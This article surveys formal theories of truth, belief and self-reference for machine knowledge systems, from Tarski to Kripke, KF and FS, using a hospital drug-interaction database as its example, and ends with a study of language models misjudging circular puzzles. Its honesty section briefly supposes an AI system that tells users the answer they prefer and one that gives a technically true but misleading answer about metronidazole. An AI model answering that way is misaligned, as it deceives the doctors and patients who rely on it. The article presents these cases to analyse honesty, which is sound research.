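# Formal foundations of truth and belief for machine knowledge systems, and the problem of circularity

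## What it means to ground a machine's beliefs, and three kinds of circularity

A machine knowledge system is a computer system that stores, infers or reports statements about the world, such as a medical database, a program that assigns probabilities to statements, or a language model that answers questions in ordinary prose. Some logicians, philosophers and AI researchers want to ground such systems. To ground a system is to specify, in axioms or in a formal theory of truth, what it believes, what would make those beliefs true, and how anyone could check that they are. Grounding requires more than accuracy, because a system can have a good record even when nobody can state what it was right about or why the record should continue.

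The project faces an old objection that definitions of truth and tests for truth are circular, because they tend to rely on the notion of truth somewhere. This objection covers at least three separate problems, one in logic, one about definitions and one about evidence, and solving one usually doesn't solve the others.

### A drug-safety knowledge base

Suppose a hospital wants a knowledge base on interactions between drugs and other substances. A knowledge base is a store of statements that a system can add to and use to answer questions. Each entry holds a statement and its source. Doctors can ask the system questions and ask how reliable its answers are. Real systems come close to this. The Drug Interaction Knowledge Base, the subject of a dissertation by Boyce (2008), predicts interactions from knowledge of how the body processes each drug. It also marks each source as supporting or refuting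 a claim. *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels to support drug safety* uses this feature to link claims to the text of product labels.

The entry "Disulfiram interacts with alcohol" is about as secure as such statements get. Disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, blocks an enzyme that clears acetaldehyde, a toxic product of alcohol. A patient who drinks while taking it develops flushing, nausea and vomiting, and in severe cases circulatory collapse.

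The claim "Metronidazole interacts with alcohol" is harder to settle. Metronidazole is a common antibiotic. According to its official product information, cited in the trial protocol *Metronidazole versus lactic acid for treating bacterial vaginosis (VITA)*, patients should avoid alcohol during treatment and for 48 hours afterwards. Yet the review *Ethanol as a Modifier of Drug Toxicity in Humans* describes the evidence as weak and debated. In a double-blind study, healthy men who took metronidazole and then alcohol showed no build-up of acetaldehyde and no reaction. The designer has to decide what to record about metronidazole in the knowledge base, and what it would mean for the entry to be correct.

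### What can be true, and what it is to believe it

Before anyone can call an entry true, they need to know what sort of thing an entry is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2004) distinguishes sentences, which belong to some language, from propositions, the abstract contents that sentences of different languages can share. If a hospital in Zurich stores "Disulfiram interagiert mit Alkohol" and one in London stores the English version, they have two sentences and one proposition. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), the logician Alfred Tarski chose sentences and concluded that truth is always relative to a language, because the same words can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another. For example, if the editors of one drug database use "interacts" for any measurable effect and the editors of another use it only for effects that endanger patients,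 an identical line can be true in one database and false in the other. Sentences suit a database because it stores strings. They suit a language model less well because it may word the same claim in many ways, and the designer then needs a criterion for when two wordings mean the same thing.

The entries contain names of drugs and a few expressions such as "interacts with". Logicians call this the object language, the language whose sentences someone is going to call true or false. A pharmacist who remarks that the metronidazole entry is not true is talking about the entries, and does so in a metalanguage. The metalanguage needs a name for each sentence of the object language, which quotation marks can provide. It also needs a truth predicate, a predicate that applies to those names and should hold of exactly the true sentences. Tarski required that for every sentence of the object language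 there be an equivalence of the kind that logicians now call a T-sentence:

The sentence "Metronidazole interacts with alcohol" is true if and only if metronidazole interacts with alcohol.

This T-sentence looks empty mostly because English appears on both sides. If the store holds the coded row INT(metronidazole, alcohol), the T-sentence connects that row with what happens in people who take the drug and drink alcohol. Tarski counted a definition of truth as adequate when all such equivalences follow from it. The equivalences specify what it takes for an entry to be true, but they don't help us find out whether it is.

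*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most common philosophical account of belief, in which believing something means taking an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. Philosophers disagree about whether that requires an inner representation or only the right pattern of behaviour. For a machine, we can use the word in a modest sense and say that the drug database believes whatever it stores or derives. A program that works with probabilities has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, say 0.99 for the disulfiram entry and 0.4 for the metronidazole entry. If a doctor asks it "Does metronidazole interact with alcohol?", the question is ambiguous, because the doctor may want the credence or a best guess. The best guess is "no" whether the credence is 0.4 or 0.01, but if the interaction is dangerous, a doctor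 would want to know which credence the program has.

Friedl and colleagues call a speaker truthful when the answer given is true, and honest when the answer is the one that the speaker's own beliefs make most probable. Suppose metronidazole does not interact with alcohol, but a system has a credence of 0.8 that it does because its data include thousands of product labels. If the system says that they interact, it is honest but untruthful. If it says that they don't because users prefer that answer, it is dishonest, and truthful only by luck. Friedl and colleagues use football referees to illustrate different ways an honest answer can be wrong. One referee trusts a linesman who happens to be mistaken; another wrongly suspects accurate linesmen of taking bribes and overrules them. The drug system can also fail because its sources contain errors, or because it weighs good sources badly.

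Researchers disagree about which property to require. *Truthful AI* (2021) argues for standards of truthfulness. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, report one reason: a system required to state only what it believes has an incentive to adjust its beliefs to fit whatever is advantageous to say. They also think that "saying what one believes" is too thin a definition of honesty. In an example they borrow, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but omits that she had a date with him the night before. A drug system could do the same by answering a question about metronidazole with "The manufacturer advises against alcohol" while its credence in the interaction is 0.05.

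Nejati-Mehr and colleagues therefore tie honesty to giving the listener reasons for trust. That seems right as an account of the word, but it depends on a settled social role with norms attached, which they find AI systems lack. The AI literature commonly keeps to the thin definition, which a designer can at least write down.

### Three views of truth

T-sentences don't settle what truth is, or whether it is anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) summarizes the correspondence view as the claim that a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. On this view, the disulfiram entry is true because of the reaction in patients' bodies, and the statement would be true even if every database had omitted it. Defenders of the view have had trouble explaining what correspondence is.

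On the coherence view, a belief is true because it fits into a coherent system of beliefs, not because of its relation to anything outside that system. This view appeals to people in computing because a program can compare its entries with one another but cannot run a clinical trial. But a large, coherent body of pharmacological errors might then count as true.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), deflationists hold that such theories mistakenly assume that truth has a nature to discover. On their view, to call the disulfiram entry true is only to say that disulfiram interacts with alcohol. The word "true" is still useful in generalisations such as "Every entry from last year's labels is true", which would otherwise require listing all the entries.

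Tarski wanted to do justice to the classical idea behind correspondence, but he declined to claim that his conception was the "right" one. Philosophers have since read him both as a correspondence theorist and as a deflationist. A designer can adopt T-sentences without settling that dispute. The coherence view is harder for a designer to ignore, because it can lead people to treat a consistency check as a test of truth.

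### Three kinds of circularity

The logical problem can start with an ordinary wish. Doctors want to ask the system how reliable it is, so its designers let entries mention other entries and add the word "true" to the object language. A curator writes entry 4071 to flag a mistake in entry 4070 but mistypes the number, so the new entry reads "Entry 4071 is not true." Call this sentence s. Its T-sentence is "s is true if and only if entry 4071 is not true." Since entry 4071 is s, it follows that s is true if and only if s is not true, which is a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the system could derive that disulfiram is safe with wine.

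Tarski built the paradox in the same way, with a sentence that referred to itself by page and line. The paradox requires a language with names for its own sentences, a truth predicate for them, and the usual laws of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes such a language as one with enough resources to talk about its own semantics. The paradox does not depend on facts about drugs, evidence or experts, so even a flawless set of clinical trials would not help. Tarski's remedy, which his theorem on the undefinability of truth supports, was to keep the truth predicate in the metalanguage, but this is awkward for a system that has to report on itself.

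A definition can also be circular without producing a paradox. Suppose the designers write in their documentation that an entry is true when experts have confirmed it, and explain elsewhere that to confirm an entry is to show that it is true. These definitions don't lead to a contradiction, but they don't tell the reader what either term means.

Tarski faced a subtler version of this charge. Any definition of truth uses words such as "or" and "if and only if", and logicians often explain these words by stating when the compounds are true. For example, "A or B" is true when at least one of A and B is true. Critics concluded that the definition presupposes truth. Tarski replied that these explanations are not part of the system of logic itself, where logicians either leave the connectives undefined or define them through one another, never through "true" and "false". He also avoided using truth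 to define satisfaction, the relation between a thing and a condition it meets, from which he built his definition of truth. The natural explanation, that snow satisfies "x is white" because "snow is white" is true, would have made his definition circular, so he began with the simplest conditions and worked up to compound ones.

It is still unclear how anyone could recognise a correct definition of truth without already understanding truth. T-sentences provide a partial answer. To check that a definition yields the T-sentence for the metronidazole entry, a reader must understand the entry, but does not need to have a theory of truth or know whether metronidazole interacts with alcohol.

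Even if the language is consistent and the definition adequate, an epistemic problem begins when someone has to know which statements are true. To find out how often the hospital's system is right, a tester compares its answers with an answer key, a set of statements already labelled true or false. Whoever wrote the key must already have had true beliefs about drugs.

The choice of key can decide the result. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland on six blood-thinning drugs. Of 2,496 interactions, only 13.2% appeared in all three databases, and 63.8% appeared in just one. Lexi-Interact listed the most, 1,912, and MediQ the fewest, 783. Suppose a new system copied Lexi-Interact exactly. A tester who used Lexi-Interact as the key would find no errors, but one who used MediQ and counted every omission as a "no" would mark at least 1,129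 of the 1,912 entries (59%) wrong. A score therefore measures agreement with a key, and how much that agreement is worth depends on the key. The disagreement among the databases does not prove that any of them contains falsehoods, because editors may omit interactions they think are too slight to list.

A commenter on an Alignment Forum post about *Truthful AI* argues that a 16th-century society using such methods would have ended up with an AI that recommended leeches for fever. The commenter assumes that a society labels as true whatever most of its members believe. But the example counts against equating majority belief with truth. The imagined AI would have been dangerous because leeches did not cure fevers, whatever most people thought.

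Philosophers speak of epistemic circularity when someone uses a source of belief to establish that the same source is reliable. The hospital's system would be a crude example if it checked its reliability by comparing its answers with its own entries. Software can detect some loops. For example, Boyce's knowledge base helps identify what the dissertation calls a "circular line of evidence support", a pattern that points to fallacious reasoning by the curators. But a program can find a loop only among the links it stores. If the curators learned their pharmacology from the textbooks that also shaped the sources, the database does not record that connection. Philosophers disagree about whether epistemic circularity is always harmful.

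People who treat the three problems as one tend to expect a single repair to fix them all. Keeping "true" out of the entries prevents the paradox but doesn't answer the question about metronidazole. A large clinical trial might answer that question, but it would do nothing about entry 4071.

### The systems, and the designer's steps

Databases and logical knowledge bases store explicit sentences and derive others by rule, so a designer can inspect what such a system believes. A probabilistic predictor assigns a credence to each statement it is given. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that would estimate the probability of a natural-language statement from data in which "someone claimed x" and x are separate statements. They call a predictor honest if its data and starting assumptions determine its outputs,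 regardless of the effects of its answers, and they accept that an honest predictor can be mistaken.

A language model produces text, and its beliefs, if it has any, are somewhere in the activity of a neural network. Researchers can sometimes work out what a model assesses to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the concept of honesty as "operationally undefined" in cases where they cannot.

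The designer of such a system first decides which truth predicate its language may use and which sentences that predicate applies to. The designer then specifies what the system believes beyond the sentences it stores and, if it works with probabilities, what probabilities it should assign to statements about its own probabilities. To connect these beliefs to the world, the designer must state what it would mean for the metronidazole entry to depend on what metronidazole does, and find a way to estimate the truth when labels and trials disagree. The designer then trains the system with feedback meant to produce honest answers and with data that distinguish a manufacturer's claim from the fact it concerns. If the system is a neural network, the designer must also read its beliefs from its internal activity to check its answers. Finally, the designer tries to prove that the finished system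 meets its specification, and must decide what still has to be taken on trust despite the proof.

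## Choosing a truth predicate for the system's language

The hospital's doctors want to ask how many entries are true, and its curators want to write entries such as "Every entry from last year's labels is true." Entry 4071 is an example of what can go wrong if the designer just adds the word "true" and accepts every T-sentence. The designer can instead keep the word out of the object language, apply it only to entries that do not contain it (typed truth), or apply it to everything and give up some of the usual laws of truth (type-free truth). All three options have drawbacks because of a theorem of Tarski's.

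### The diagonal lemma and Tarski's theorem

Once the language can express a little arithmetic, the software can't prevent self-reference just by rejecting entries that mention their own number, as entry 4071 does. A computer stores each sentence as a string of bits, which is a number, so a language that can describe numbers can describe its own sentences. Logicians call such a numbering a Gödel coding and write ⌜φ⌝ for the name of the number assigned to sentence φ.

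The diagonal lemma, due to Kurt Gödel and Rudolf Carnap, concerns formulas with a gap in them, such as "x is even" or "x is the code of a short sentence". For every formula Ψ(x) whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence θ such that

θ ↔ Ψ(⌜θ⌝)

holds. As Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, explains, "holds" can mean that the equivalence is true of the natural numbers, or that a theory such as Robinson arithmetic (a weak set of axioms for addition and multiplication) proves it. Either way, θ is equivalent to the statement that θ has the property Ψ.

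The proof relies on substitution. Putting a numeral in place of a variable is a mechanical operation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* points out that the matching operation on code numbers is mechanical too, so arithmetic can express it. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence formed by putting the numeral n in place of the variable in formula number n. The formula Ψ(d(x)) has some code number k. Let θ be the sentence Ψ(d(k)). Since θ is the result of putting k into formula number k, d(k) is the code of θ, so θ attributes Ψ to its own code. It does this by describing a calculation whose result is that code, not by containing a label for itself, so a filter that looked for entries citing their own number would miss it.

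Many logicians find this proof unsatisfying, and Salehi quotes Vann McGee's complaint that it has a "rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". Serény's *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* traces the proof to an old puzzle about adjectives. An adjective is heterological if it does not describe itself. For example, "long" is heterological because it is not a long word. The puzzle is whether "heterological" is itself heterological. The function d applies each formula to its own name, as the puzzle does with adjectives.

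Tarski's theorem follows in four lines.

1. Suppose that some formula Γ(x) defines truth, so that Γ(⌜η⌝) ↔ η holds for every sentence η of the language.
2. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬Γ(x). There is a sentence λ such that λ ↔ ¬Γ(⌜λ⌝).
3. Since λ is a sentence of the language, line 1 covers it, so Γ(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give λ ↔ ¬λ, which is impossible.

No formula of the language defines truth for that language. Adding T as a new, undefined symbol and asserting all the T-sentences also fails. *A Reunion of Godel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) proves that Robinson arithmetic is inconsistent with the full set of T-sentences for any formula.

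Salehi also proves the converse, that the undefinability of truth implies the diagonal lemma for sentences about the natural numbers. If no formula defines truth, then for any formula Ψ, ¬Ψ does not define it, so the equivalence between ¬Ψ(⌜θ⌝) and θ fails for some sentence θ. One of the two is then true and the other false, so Ψ(⌜θ⌝) and θ have the same truth value. The undefinability theorem can also be proved without the liar paradox. One proof Salehi presents uses Berry's paradox, about the least number that no short formula defines. With a truth predicate, the language could express "this formula defines that number", and a short formula would then define the number after all. Salehi allows that people can debate whether this proof is free of circularity, but a filter designed to detect liar sentences would miss the Berry construction.

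### Languages that escape the theorem

The proof needs a language that can name its own sentences and describe substitution in them. Many databases can do neither. In *Knowledge Interchange Format*, a draft standard for exchanging knowledge between programs, Genesereth calls a knowledge base "baselevel" if it never quotes a sentence and never uses the standard's truth predicate. The standard defines an ordinary database as a system whose assertions are all baselevel and contain no variables or logical operators. A store of rows like INT(disulfiram, alcohol) fits this description. Its designer can define truth for the rows in a separate layer of software, with one clause for each relation. For example, a row INT(x, y) is true if and only if the substance named x interacts with the substance named y. The rows can't include a liar sentence, because no row can name a row.

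Richer languages can define truth for parts of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) notes that arithmetic has a definable truth predicate for its quantifier-free sentences, and for any class of sentences whose quantifiers ("for every", "there is") stay within a fixed limit of complexity. The diagonal lemma still supplies a liar sentence for each such predicate. But the liar sentence contains the predicate, which makes it too complex to fall within the limit, so the predicate doesn't have to satisfy its T-sentence. If doctors only ask questions with at most two alternations of "every" and "some", the designer can give them a truth predicate that covers every question they ask.

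Extending a simple language without changing its syntax can bring paradoxes back. RDF, the base language of the Semantic Web, stores simple statements as a graph. In *Building the Semantic Web Tower from RDF Straw*, Patel-Schneider (2005) argued that extending RDF to full first-order logic in the same syntax causes diagonal paradoxes that make its semantics collapse. Hayes (2002) had said of an earlier example of Patel-Schneider's that it "isn't really a paradox", though it had "some bite".

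### Typed truth

The Knowledge Interchange Format has a typed truth predicate, wtr, for "weakly true". If a sentence p doesn't contain wtr, then wtr applies to p if and only if p. If p does contain wtr, then wtr is false of it. The predicate is meant to let one program send another a general rule, such as "every sentence of the form 'if p then p' is true", instead of an infinite list of sentences. Genesereth admits that wtr is "a cheat" as an account of truth, but it is easy to understand and program. Hawke told a researcher who had proposed a richer predicate that the standards committee had dropped one of that kind in 1995, mostly because wtr was simpler to implement.

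The cheat makes wtr false of some sentences that hold. For example, "wtr applies to the disulfiram entry" holds, but wtr is false of it because it contains wtr. A liar sentence written with wtr states that wtr is false of that same sentence. This is correct, because the sentence contains wtr, so the system can prove the liar sentence and also deny that it is weakly true.

Logicians have studied what typed theories prove, usually with Peano arithmetic (PA) as the base. PA has the standard axioms for addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. PA can also serve as a theory of sentences because the sentences have code numbers.

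The simplest typed theory, TB, adds to PA a T-sentence for every sentence that doesn't contain T. A stronger version, UTB, also covers formulas with a free variable. In the drug example, UTB would give "for every drug x, the sentence 'x interacts with alcohol' is true if and only if x interacts with alcohol", while TB would give this only for one drug at a time.

TB and UTB are both conservative over PA, which means that any sentence without T that they prove is already provable in PA. A proof in TB is finite, so it uses the T-sentences of only finitely many sentences φ₁, …, φₙ. If we replace T(x) throughout the proof with "x is ⌜φ₁⌝ and φ₁, or x is ⌜φ₂⌝ and φ₂, …", we get a proof in PA. For UTB, we can instead replace T(x) with a truth predicate of bounded complexity.

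The same finiteness makes these theories weak. Tarski observed that T-sentences do not prove that, for every sentence, the sentence or its negation is true. They do not even prove the general law that a conjunction is true if both its parts are. They prove each instance of this law, but a curator who wants to reason about all entries at once needs the general law.

The compositional theory, CT, has those laws as axioms. With A and B standing for any sentences of arithmetic without T, they are:

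- An atomic sentence is true if and only if PA's own definable predicate for atomic truths applies to it.
- T(¬A) ↔ ¬T(A)
- T(A ∧ B) ↔ T(A) ∧ T(B)
- T(A ∨ B) ↔ T(A) ∨ T(B)
- "Every v is such that A(v)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n.
- "Some v is such that A(v)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for some number n.

How much the theory proves depends on induction. If the designer allows induction only for properties expressed without T, the theory (written CT⁻) is conservative over PA. If induction may also use T, the theory (written CT) proves that PA is consistent. First, CT proves that every axiom of PA is true, which requires induction with T for PA's induction axioms. Next, it proves that each rule of inference preserves truth. By induction on the length of proofs, everything that PA proves is then true. Since "0 = 1" is not true, PA does not prove it, so PA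 is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so CT proves a statement about numbers that PA cannot.

This matters to deflationists, who hold that the word "true" is only a device for generalising. If they are right, axioms for truth shouldn't yield new facts about anything else. Several philosophers in the 1990s, among them Leon Horsten, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland, concluded that a deflationist's theory of truth should be conservative. CT isn't conservative, although its axioms look like plain statements of how truth works.

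A deflationist can reply that the new theorems come from the extra induction, since CT⁻ is conservative. Later work has made that reply harder to defend. CT⁻ has models containing infinitely large "numbers", and so also "sentences" of infinite length. In some of them the predicate T applies to an endless disjunction "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …", every part of which is false. To exclude this, we might add the principle that a true disjunction, of whatever finite length, has at least one true part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 proof by Cezary Cieśliński, Mateusz Łełyk and Bartosz Wcisło that adding this principle makes the theory non-conservative, even with no extra induction. Adding only the converse, that a disjunction with a true part is true, leaves the theory conservative. Kentaro Fujimoto has used the non-conservativeness result for a stronger argument against deflationism,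 which others have criticised. The result seems to me a real difficulty for anyone who says that truth is *only* a device for generalising, because the principle is such a basic fact about "or".

Conservativity is a useful safety property for the hospital because adding a conservative truth theory can't change what the system concludes about drugs. The consistency proof is less useful than it may sound. CT proves that PA's theorems are true by first proving that PA's axioms are true, and it uses those same axioms to do so. If the drug store holds "Metronidazole interacts with alcohol" as an axiom, the same reasoning proves that this entry is true, but someone who doubted the entry would learn nothing from the proof because it assumes the entry.

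### Why some systems need more than typed truth

Suppose one curator writes "Entry 12 is true", and a second writes that this comment is not true. The second comment needs a second truth predicate, T₂, that applies to sentences containing the first predicate. A third comment may need T₃, and so on.

In *Languages with Self-Reference I*, Perlis argues that such levels are too restrictive for a reasoning machine. We may want the machine to represent that John has a false belief without knowing the level of that belief, but no single sentence in a language with levels covers every level. A system that corrects its own mistakes has the same need. It should be able to remember that it once believed B, learn that B is wrong, and conclude that "all my beliefs are true" was false.

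Sometimes statements cannot be assigned levels. In one of Perlis's examples, Bill tells Sue that whatever John said about him is a lie, but John had said that Sue can trust what Bill says. Either remark is harmless if Sue hears only that one, but each is about the other, so neither can be on a lower level.

The full set of type-free T-sentences is inconsistent, as Tarski's theorem shows. One might hope to keep as many of them as possible and drop only the troublemakers. McGee showed in 1992 why this doesn't work, and a version of the trick can be put into the drug store. Let entry 5000 read "Entry 5000 is true if and only if metronidazole interacts with alcohol." Its T-sentence is:

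Entry 5000 is true if and only if (entry 5000 is true if and only if metronidazole interacts with alcohol).

Suppose entry 5000 states "Entry 5000 is true if and only if metronidazole interacts with alcohol." If the entry is true, then what it states holds, so metronidazole interacts with alcohol. If it is not true, then what it states does not hold; the left side of the "if and only if" is false, so the right side must be true, and the same conclusion follows. The T-sentence for entry 5000 therefore implies an answer to a question that trials have not settled. A similar entry 5001, with "does not interact" in place of "interacts", has a T-sentence that implies the opposite. Each T-sentence is consistent by itself, and logic gives the designer no basis for choosing between them. McGee proved that there are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of T-sentences over PA. Many consistent sets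 imply false statements of arithmetic.

### Kripke's construction

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory builds up truth values from the facts in rounds. Every sentence starts as undecided, and in each round we evaluate all the sentences again using the values from the round before. Under the strong Kleene rules, the negation of an undecided sentence is undecided. An "or" sentence is true as soon as one part is true, false when both parts are false, and otherwise undecided. The table applies these rules to six entries, including a liar sentence (entry 5) and a "truth-teller" (entry 6).

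| Entry | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disulfiram interacts with alcohol. | ? | true | true | true | true |
| 2. Entry 1 is true. | ? | ? | true | true | true |
| 3. Entry 2 is not true. | ? | ? | ? | false | false |
| 4. Entry 1 is true or entry 5 is true. | ? | ? | true | true | true |
| 5. Entry 5 is not true. | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 6. Entry 6 is true. | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

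Round 4 changes nothing, so the construction has reached a fixed point, an assignment that stays the same when we apply the rules again. Sentences that get a value are called "grounded". Entry 4 is grounded even though it mentions the liar, because its other half is enough to make it true. In a language with quantifiers, the rounds have to continue past all the finite ones, but they still reach a fixed point because no later round removes a value.

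The liar (entry 5) and the truth-teller (entry 6) both stay undecided here. If we start by declaring the truth-teller true or false, the next round confirms that value, so it has a value in some larger fixed points. If we declare the liar true, the next round makes it false, and vice versa, so no fixed point gives it a value.

Someone must supply the value of entry 1 for the construction to work. If the designer enters a wrong value for disulfiram, the same rules spread the error to entries 2, 3 and 4. Looking at the finished table, we also want to say that the liar, entry 5, is not true, but in Kripke's language that very sentence is entry 5, and it has no value. Perlis quotes Kripke's admission that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

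### KF and FS

A program can't run through infinitely many rounds, but it can reason from axioms that describe the result. The Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, which logicians credit to Solomon Feferman, adds such axioms to PA, with induction for T. Now A and B may be any sentences, including ones that contain T:

- T agrees with PA's own predicate on atomic sentences of arithmetic and on their negations.
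- T(T(A)) ↔ T(A)
- T(¬T(A)) ↔ T(¬A)
- T(¬¬A) ↔ T(A)
- T(A ∧ B) ↔ T(A) ∧ T(B), and T(¬(A ∧ B)) ↔ T(¬A) ∨ T(¬B)
- The corresponding pairs of axioms hold for "or", "every" and "some".

KF lacks the law T(¬A) ↔ ¬T(A). This law is inconsistent with T(T(A)) ↔ T(A), so every theory of this kind has to give up one of them. The liar sentence L, which is ¬T(⌜L⌝), shows the effect. The third axiom, applied to L, gives T(L) ↔ T(¬L), so either L and its negation are both true (a "glut") or neither is (a "gap"). Many authors add an axiom that rules out gluts, as Kripke did. KF then proves that L is not true and, because L is equivalent to that claim, also proves L.

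Perlis builds a close relative of KF and accepts this consequence. In that system, "true" means grounded and true, and the liar isn't grounded, so neither theorem is false. For Bill and John, the system concludes that neither remark is true and derives no contradiction. I think this is reasonable for a machine whose users know what "true" means in it, but awkward for one that answers doctors in English, because a doctor would expect the system to call its own assertions true. Halbach and Horsten have tried to avoid the mismatch by weakening the logic of KF, and found that the weaker logic also proves fewer theorems of plain arithmetic.

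The Friedman–Sheard theory, FS, makes the opposite choice. It keeps T(¬A) ↔ ¬T(A) and extends all the compositional axioms of CT to sentences containing T. In place of T(T(A)) ↔ T(A) it has two rules:

- From a proof of A, infer T(A).
- From a proof of T(A), infer A.

In the Friedman–Sheard theory (FS), a sentence is provable exactly when the statement that it is true is provable. The rules that allow this apply only to theorems, not to assumptions made for the sake of argument, so the liar sentence doesn't produce a contradiction. Truth in FS is fully classical. The theory matches the finite stages of revision theory, in which one starts from a guess about which circular sentences are true and repeatedly re-evaluates it.

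The drawback of FS is ω-inconsistency. For some property, FS proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, yet also proves that some number lacks it. The usual example uses the series "γ is true", "it is true that γ is true", and so on, where γ is a sentence equivalent to "some member of this series fails". Suppose γ were false. Then every member of the series holds, so γ is true. Each member after the first states that the one before it is true, so all the members are true. By the axiom for "every", the claim that they all hold is also true. That claim is the negation of γ, so by the negation axiom γ is not true, a contradiction. Hence FS proves γ, and therefore that some member fails. But by the first rule, FS also proves each member of the series, one at a time.

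A system running on FS would report that the series contains an exception, yet it would refute every candidate its users named. Its arithmetic would still be correct, since every theorem of FS that doesn't mention truth is correct. KF is also much stronger than FS. FS can recover every finite level of Tarski's hierarchy of truth predicates, while KF can also recover infinitely many levels beyond those.

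Typed truth is probably enough for a hospital database, with one level for the reliability of ordinary entries and a second for comments on them. KF becomes attractive when the system has to record what people say about one another's statements without knowing in advance how those statements refer to one another.

### Weaver's system for assertibility

A recent alternative gives up a different principle. *A Formal System for Reasoning About Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) adds predicates for assertibility and meaningfulness alongside truth. A sentence is assertible if "we can be rationally compelled to affirm it". The meaningfulness predicate is included because a sentence about its own truth may have no clear meaning, and then we can't learn from its T-sentence what its truth would be. Weaver therefore adopts T-sentences conditionally. If A is meaningful, then "A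 is true if and only if A" is assertible, and if A is not meaningful, then it is assertible that A is not true.

The logic is intuitionistic, so "A or not A" is not automatically available. Weaver accepts that, at least for meaningful A, if A then A is assertible, meaning that we are rationally compelled to affirm it. Weaver does not accept the converse as an axiom, though it looks just as obvious, and allows only a rule that lets us infer A once we have proved that A is assertible. One reason is a new liar sentence, "This sentence is not assertible." With the axiom, if the sentence were assertible, it would not be assertible, so it is not assertible. But this proves the sentence, which makes it assertible after all. The other reason is circularity. If we justify the axiom by our confidence that compelling proofs never lead to falsehoods, and then use the axiom in proofs that we count as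 compelling, our confidence rests on itself. Weaver compares this to an axiom system that affirms its own consistency.

In the resulting system, if the ordinary liar is meaningful then "0 = 1" is assertible. The system proves that the liar is not not meaningful, which in intuitionistic logic is weaker than proving it meaningful. This leaves open whether the liar has a meaning, and Weaver proves that no contradiction follows. But the system can't rule out that "0 = 1" is assertible, and adding an axiom that it isn't would make the system inconsistent. The language is also very small, with no quantifiers and no subject matter apart from assertibility, truth and meaningfulness, so it could not express "Every entry from last year's labels is true." At present the system is more useful as a proof that the combination is possible than as a basis for a database.

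### How language models handle circular statements

A language model learns the word "true" from text rather than using a truth predicate chosen by its designer, so how it treats circular uses of the word is an empirical question. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) studies a kind of circularity that is consistent but that Kripke's construction leaves undecided. For example, suppose A says that B's statement is true, B says that C's statement is false, and C says that A's statement is false and B's is true. If every statement starts as undecided, each depends on another undecided statement, and no round of the construction settles any of them. But A's and B's statements must have the same value, so C's statement, which implies that they differ, is false. B's statement is therefore true, and so is A's, which is the only consistent solution.

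Bae built 144 circular systems with four to six speakers each. Of these, 36 have no consistent solution, 52 have several, and 56 have exactly one. The main analysis used those 56. Models had to classify one statement as true, false, underdetermined or inconsistent, and the prompt defined "inconsistent" to mean that no assignment satisfies all the conditions. "Inconsistent" is therefore always the wrong answer for these 56 systems, and Bae calls that answer a phantom paradox.

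Each of the 56 systems had a "grounded twin", in which Bae replaced the references that closed a circle with their values in the solution. The twin has the same right answer, but one can reach it step by step. Each system appeared twice, once as true and false statements and once as switches that are on or off, so the table gives the number of "inconsistent" answers out of 112.

| Model | Circular systems | Grounded twins | Difference in percentage points |
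|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69 | 5 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 62 | 49 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 1 | 11.6 |

The average difference was 31.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.9 to 36.2. Average accuracy was 32% on the circular systems and 72% on the twins. Qwen's difference was small because it rarely made the mistake. The smaller Llama's difference, which was not statistically significant, was small because the model also called nearly half of the grounded twins inconsistent.

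The effect was about as large for switches as for true and false statements, so the word "true" doesn't cause it. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain it either, because the gap remained (37.1 points) when Bae compared the circular systems with non-circular ones whose text was about equally predictable to the models. To test whether difficulty explains the effect, Bae rewrote each circular system as a list of logical constraints with the same solutions and no statements about truth. The models did worse on these, getting 18% correct, but they answered "inconsistent" 36.4 points less often than on the circular versions. Most of their wrong answers were "underdetermined".

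Bae concludes that the models treat circularity as a sign of contradiction when stepwise reasoning can't resolve it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because every circular system in the main dataset is also ungrounded. Only 64 natural-language items separate the two properties. On those, the models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often for ungrounded self-reference than for grounded self-reference with the same solution. Bae also tried to read the correct answer from the models' internal activations. This worked for grounded twins but not for circular systems or the constraint versions, so a missing internal answer can't by itself produce the phantom paradox. The four models are open and much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, and Bae notes that closed models, or models trained on such puzzles, may behave differently.

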